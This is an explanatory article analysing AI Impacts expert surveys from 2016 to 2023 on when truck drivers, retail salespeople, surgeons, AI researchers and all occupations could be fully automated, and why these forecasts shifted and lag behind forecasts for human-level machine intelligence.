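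### Job by job in 2016

The most complete figures are for 2016, when AI Impacts published the median answer to every question about occupations. Half of the respondents gave the years in the middle column, and the other half gave the percentages on the right.

| Occupation | Years until a 10%, 50%, 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
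| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Last occupation (respondent's choice) | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

Both groups put the jobs in the same order and agreed that truck driving had an even chance of becoming fully automatable within ten years. They agreed much less about surgeons and AI researchers, so the order of the jobs is better evidence of what respondents believed than any particular forecast year.

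People who doubted FAOL were not necessarily sceptical about automation in general. In the fixed-years group, the median chance of automation within the same 50 years was 95 percent for truck drivers and 3 percent for all occupations.

### Combined dates in the three waves

The aggregate forecast averages the curves of both groups and gives one date per job. It can differ widely from the medians. For FAOL in 2016, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities group was a 50% chance within 90 years, while the aggregate forecast reached 50% at 122 years.

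In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues put the aggregate 50 percent year at 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. Their article on the later waves plots the forecasts for individual jobs on charts without printing the years, but the 2023 chart is in order of date, which allows a rough estimate. Truck driver falls between two tasks that their preprint puts 12 years away, so its date was about 2035. Retail salesperson comes slightly earlier. Surgeon comes after a task that was 27 years away, and AI researcher comes after surgeon.

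By this estimate, truck driving was 11 years away in 2016 and 12 years away in 2023, so the forecast date moved later. The forecast for retail salespeople was also delayed. In 2016 the fixed-years group's median chance of automating the occupation within 20 years was 60 percent, and in 2023, according to Adamczewski, it was 50 percent. Surgeons also had a later date in 2023 than in 2016. Of the four named occupations, only AI researcher had an earlier one.

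The article does print the years for FAOL and for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

(The article's text gives 2136 for FAOL in 2016, but 2138 agrees with the 122 years in the 2017 paper.)

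The later FAOL date in 2022 may be due in large part to chance. Only 97 people answered the question in 2016. If most of their curves were close to either 0 or 100 percent, as many were in 2023, the typical sampling error in the average would be about 5 percentage points. The 2023 forecast rose by about half a point a year as it approached 50 percent and more slowly afterwards, so at that pace an error of 5 points would move the date by a decade or more. The 2022 figure, from 202 people, also has a sampling error. AI Impacts had not yet analysed the FAOL answers when it published the 2022 results, so readers at the time saw only the HLMI date, which had barely changed.

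The 2023 respondents were no more inclined than those in 2016 to think that FAOL could come early. The year by which it had a 10 percent chance was 2037, compared with 2036 in the earlier survey. The later part of the forecast did change, and the medians show this more clearly. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for an even chance of FAOL fell from 90 years in 2016 to 70 in 2023, and the wait for a 90 percent chance fell from 200 years to 100. Seven years of each drop are the time between the surveys, so as calendar dates, the even chance moved from 2106 to 2093 and the 90 percent chance from 2216 to 2123. In the fixed-years group, the median chance of FAOL within 50 years rose from 3 to 10 percent.

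### The change between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues tested whether the differences between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could be due to chance. They took the fixed-probabilities group's answers for a 50% probability and compared *trimmed means*, which are averages calculated after dropping a share of the highest and lowest answers. Trimming removes the few "never" answers, so those answers can't have produced the results.

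| Question | Years sooner in 2023 | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.04 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.007 |
| Last occupation | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | 0.03 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.005 |

The evidence of a change is good for FAOL, AI researchers and retail salespeople. It is weaker for surgeons, whose interval almost includes zero. Grace and colleagues ran the test on 39 questions, so about two would have had a p-value below 0.05 even if nobody's opinion had changed. The intervals for FAOL and the last occupation are also very wide, so the size of the change is uncertain. The test compares waiting times, so about a year of each difference comes from the fourteen months between the surveys.

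The aggregate date for truck drivers did move earlier, but the aggregate includes the fixed-years group, which the test left out. The two measures agree well for AI researchers. AI Impacts described the aggregate forecast as a quarter of a century earlier than in 2022, which is close to the 21.8 years in the table.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Progress in systems that write text and code matters much more for AI research than for truck driving, which could explain why the forecast for AI research moved so far and the one for truck driving hardly moved. The survey results can't confirm this, and part of the difference is because the truck driving forecast was only 12 years away and couldn't get much closer.

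A change in who answered is a less likely explanation. The 2023 survey was larger and covered more venues, but 58 percent of participants had published at one of the original two venues. FAOL forecasts differed by six years between the old and new venues, much less than the 48-year drop in the aggregate forecast.

Where respondents studied may also have affected the results, at least in the comparison with 2016. In that survey, people who had been undergraduates in Asia gave earlier aggregate dates for every named job than people who had been undergraduates in North America. The share who had studied in Asia rose from about 31 percent of respondents in 2016 to 39 percent of those in 2023 who answered about HLMI and whose region is known. The two groups' 2016 forecasts for HLMI differed by 44 years, but even with a difference that large, the change in shares would move an average by only three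 or four years.

Changes to the questionnaire are harder to rule out as a reason the forecasts changed. AI Impacts lists "the order and flow of the questions" among the differences from 2022, and answers about automation can depend heavily on what respondents have just read.

### The jobs respondents expected to be last

Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers about the last occupation into the job families of O*NET, a database of US occupations. Computer and mathematical jobs had the most answers (91), followed by life, physical and social science (77); healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56); management (49); and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

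Respondents disagreed widely about which job would be hardest to automate. If about as many people named a job as answered the FAOL question, the most commonly named job family accounted for only 12 percent of the answers, and the top five together for about 40 percent.

The leading family includes much of the respondents' own line of work. They may know its difficulties better than those of nursing or carpentry, or they may have reasoned that people will still be needed to build the machines that replace other workers. The order of the questions could also have influenced them, since AI researcher was the last job they considered before choosing one themselves. Clergy and counsellors belong to a family outside the top five. The instruction to ignore the advantages of being human may have discouraged respondents from naming them.

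### Why all jobs come so much later than all tasks

The aggregate forecast put FAOL later than HLMI by 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median time until a 50% chance fell by 20 years for both between 2016 and 2023, from 90 to 70 years for FAOL and from 40 to 20 years for HLMI, so the gap remained 50 years.

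In 2016, the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 10 percent for HLMI within 20 years, but only 0.01 percent for FAOL. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so those who feared a war or a collapse could have given later dates for FAOL. Adamczewski's dates for the original method allow a rough check. In 2051 the FAOL forecast reaches 20 percent, while the HLMI forecast is already above 50 percent. If disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have to put the chance that it prevents full automation by then at 60 percent or more on average, since 20 is 40 percent of 50. In 2110 the two forecasts are 50 and 80 percent, which requires a chance of only about 38 percent.

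The probability that a permanent collapse has happened can't fall over time, so a permanent collapse doesn't fit these numbers. Temporary disruptions could fit, but only if respondents thought one would probably delay automation past 2051. The missing instruction may add some years to FAOL, but is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

Question order is a better supported explanation. Respondents answered about FAOL immediately after giving a forecast for the last occupation, and the two answers are nearly the same. They were 90 and 100 years in one 2016 group, and probabilities of 3 and 3.5 percent within 50 years in the other. Respondents seem to have reused their forecast for the hardest job when they answered about FAOL.

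But the forecasts for some single occupations were also later than those for HLMI. In 2016 the median wait for an even chance of automating AI researchers was 50 years, ten years longer than for HLMI, which includes everything that AI researchers do. In 2023 the aggregate dates for both surgeons and AI researchers were later than the date for HLMI. Thinking about the hardest job can help explain why the forecasts for FAOL were later than those for these occupations, but not why the forecast for a single occupation was later than the one for all tasks.

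Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may picture physical work when thinking of occupations but not tasks, or may have read the question as being about adoption. Neither explanation fits the occupation of AI researcher well, because the work is mostly done at a computer and AI companies would have strong reasons to adopt machines that could do it. It seems more likely that when people read the name of a job, they think of everything its holder does, including the parts that are hard to describe, while "every task" remains abstract. If so, the wording matters even without the final questions in the sequence. No participant received both sets of questions in the usual random assignment, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from order.

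Another part of the survey gives some support to the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. In 2023 the median time left to reach human level was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, human-level performance in one area of research is a much easier goal than automating every job.

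### Judging the forecasts against events

None of the aggregate dates for individual jobs has arrived yet. The earliest is 2027, the 2016 forecast for truck drivers. The 2016 medians were slightly earlier, with an even chance that truck drivers would be fully automatable by 2026. Missing that date would not show that the forecast was wrong, since it left an equal chance that automation would take longer. The year 2036 will be a stronger test, because it was the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 90 percent chance.

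Partial automation would not meet the survey's definition. A truck that drives itself only on selected highways would not count, and neither would a surgical robot that a surgeon controls or one that can perform only a single operation.

The 2023 survey covered parts of AI research as well as the whole job. Grace and colleagues' preprint reports an even chance that machines could replicate a published machine-learning study within 12 years, and that they could carry out a new study and write it up well enough for a leading conference within 19 years, or by about 2042. The date for automating the whole occupation was later than the date for surgeons, which was after 2053. The forecasts therefore leave more than a decade between the first such paper and the automation of the job, so an early machine-written paper would not by itself show that the date for AI researchers was too late.
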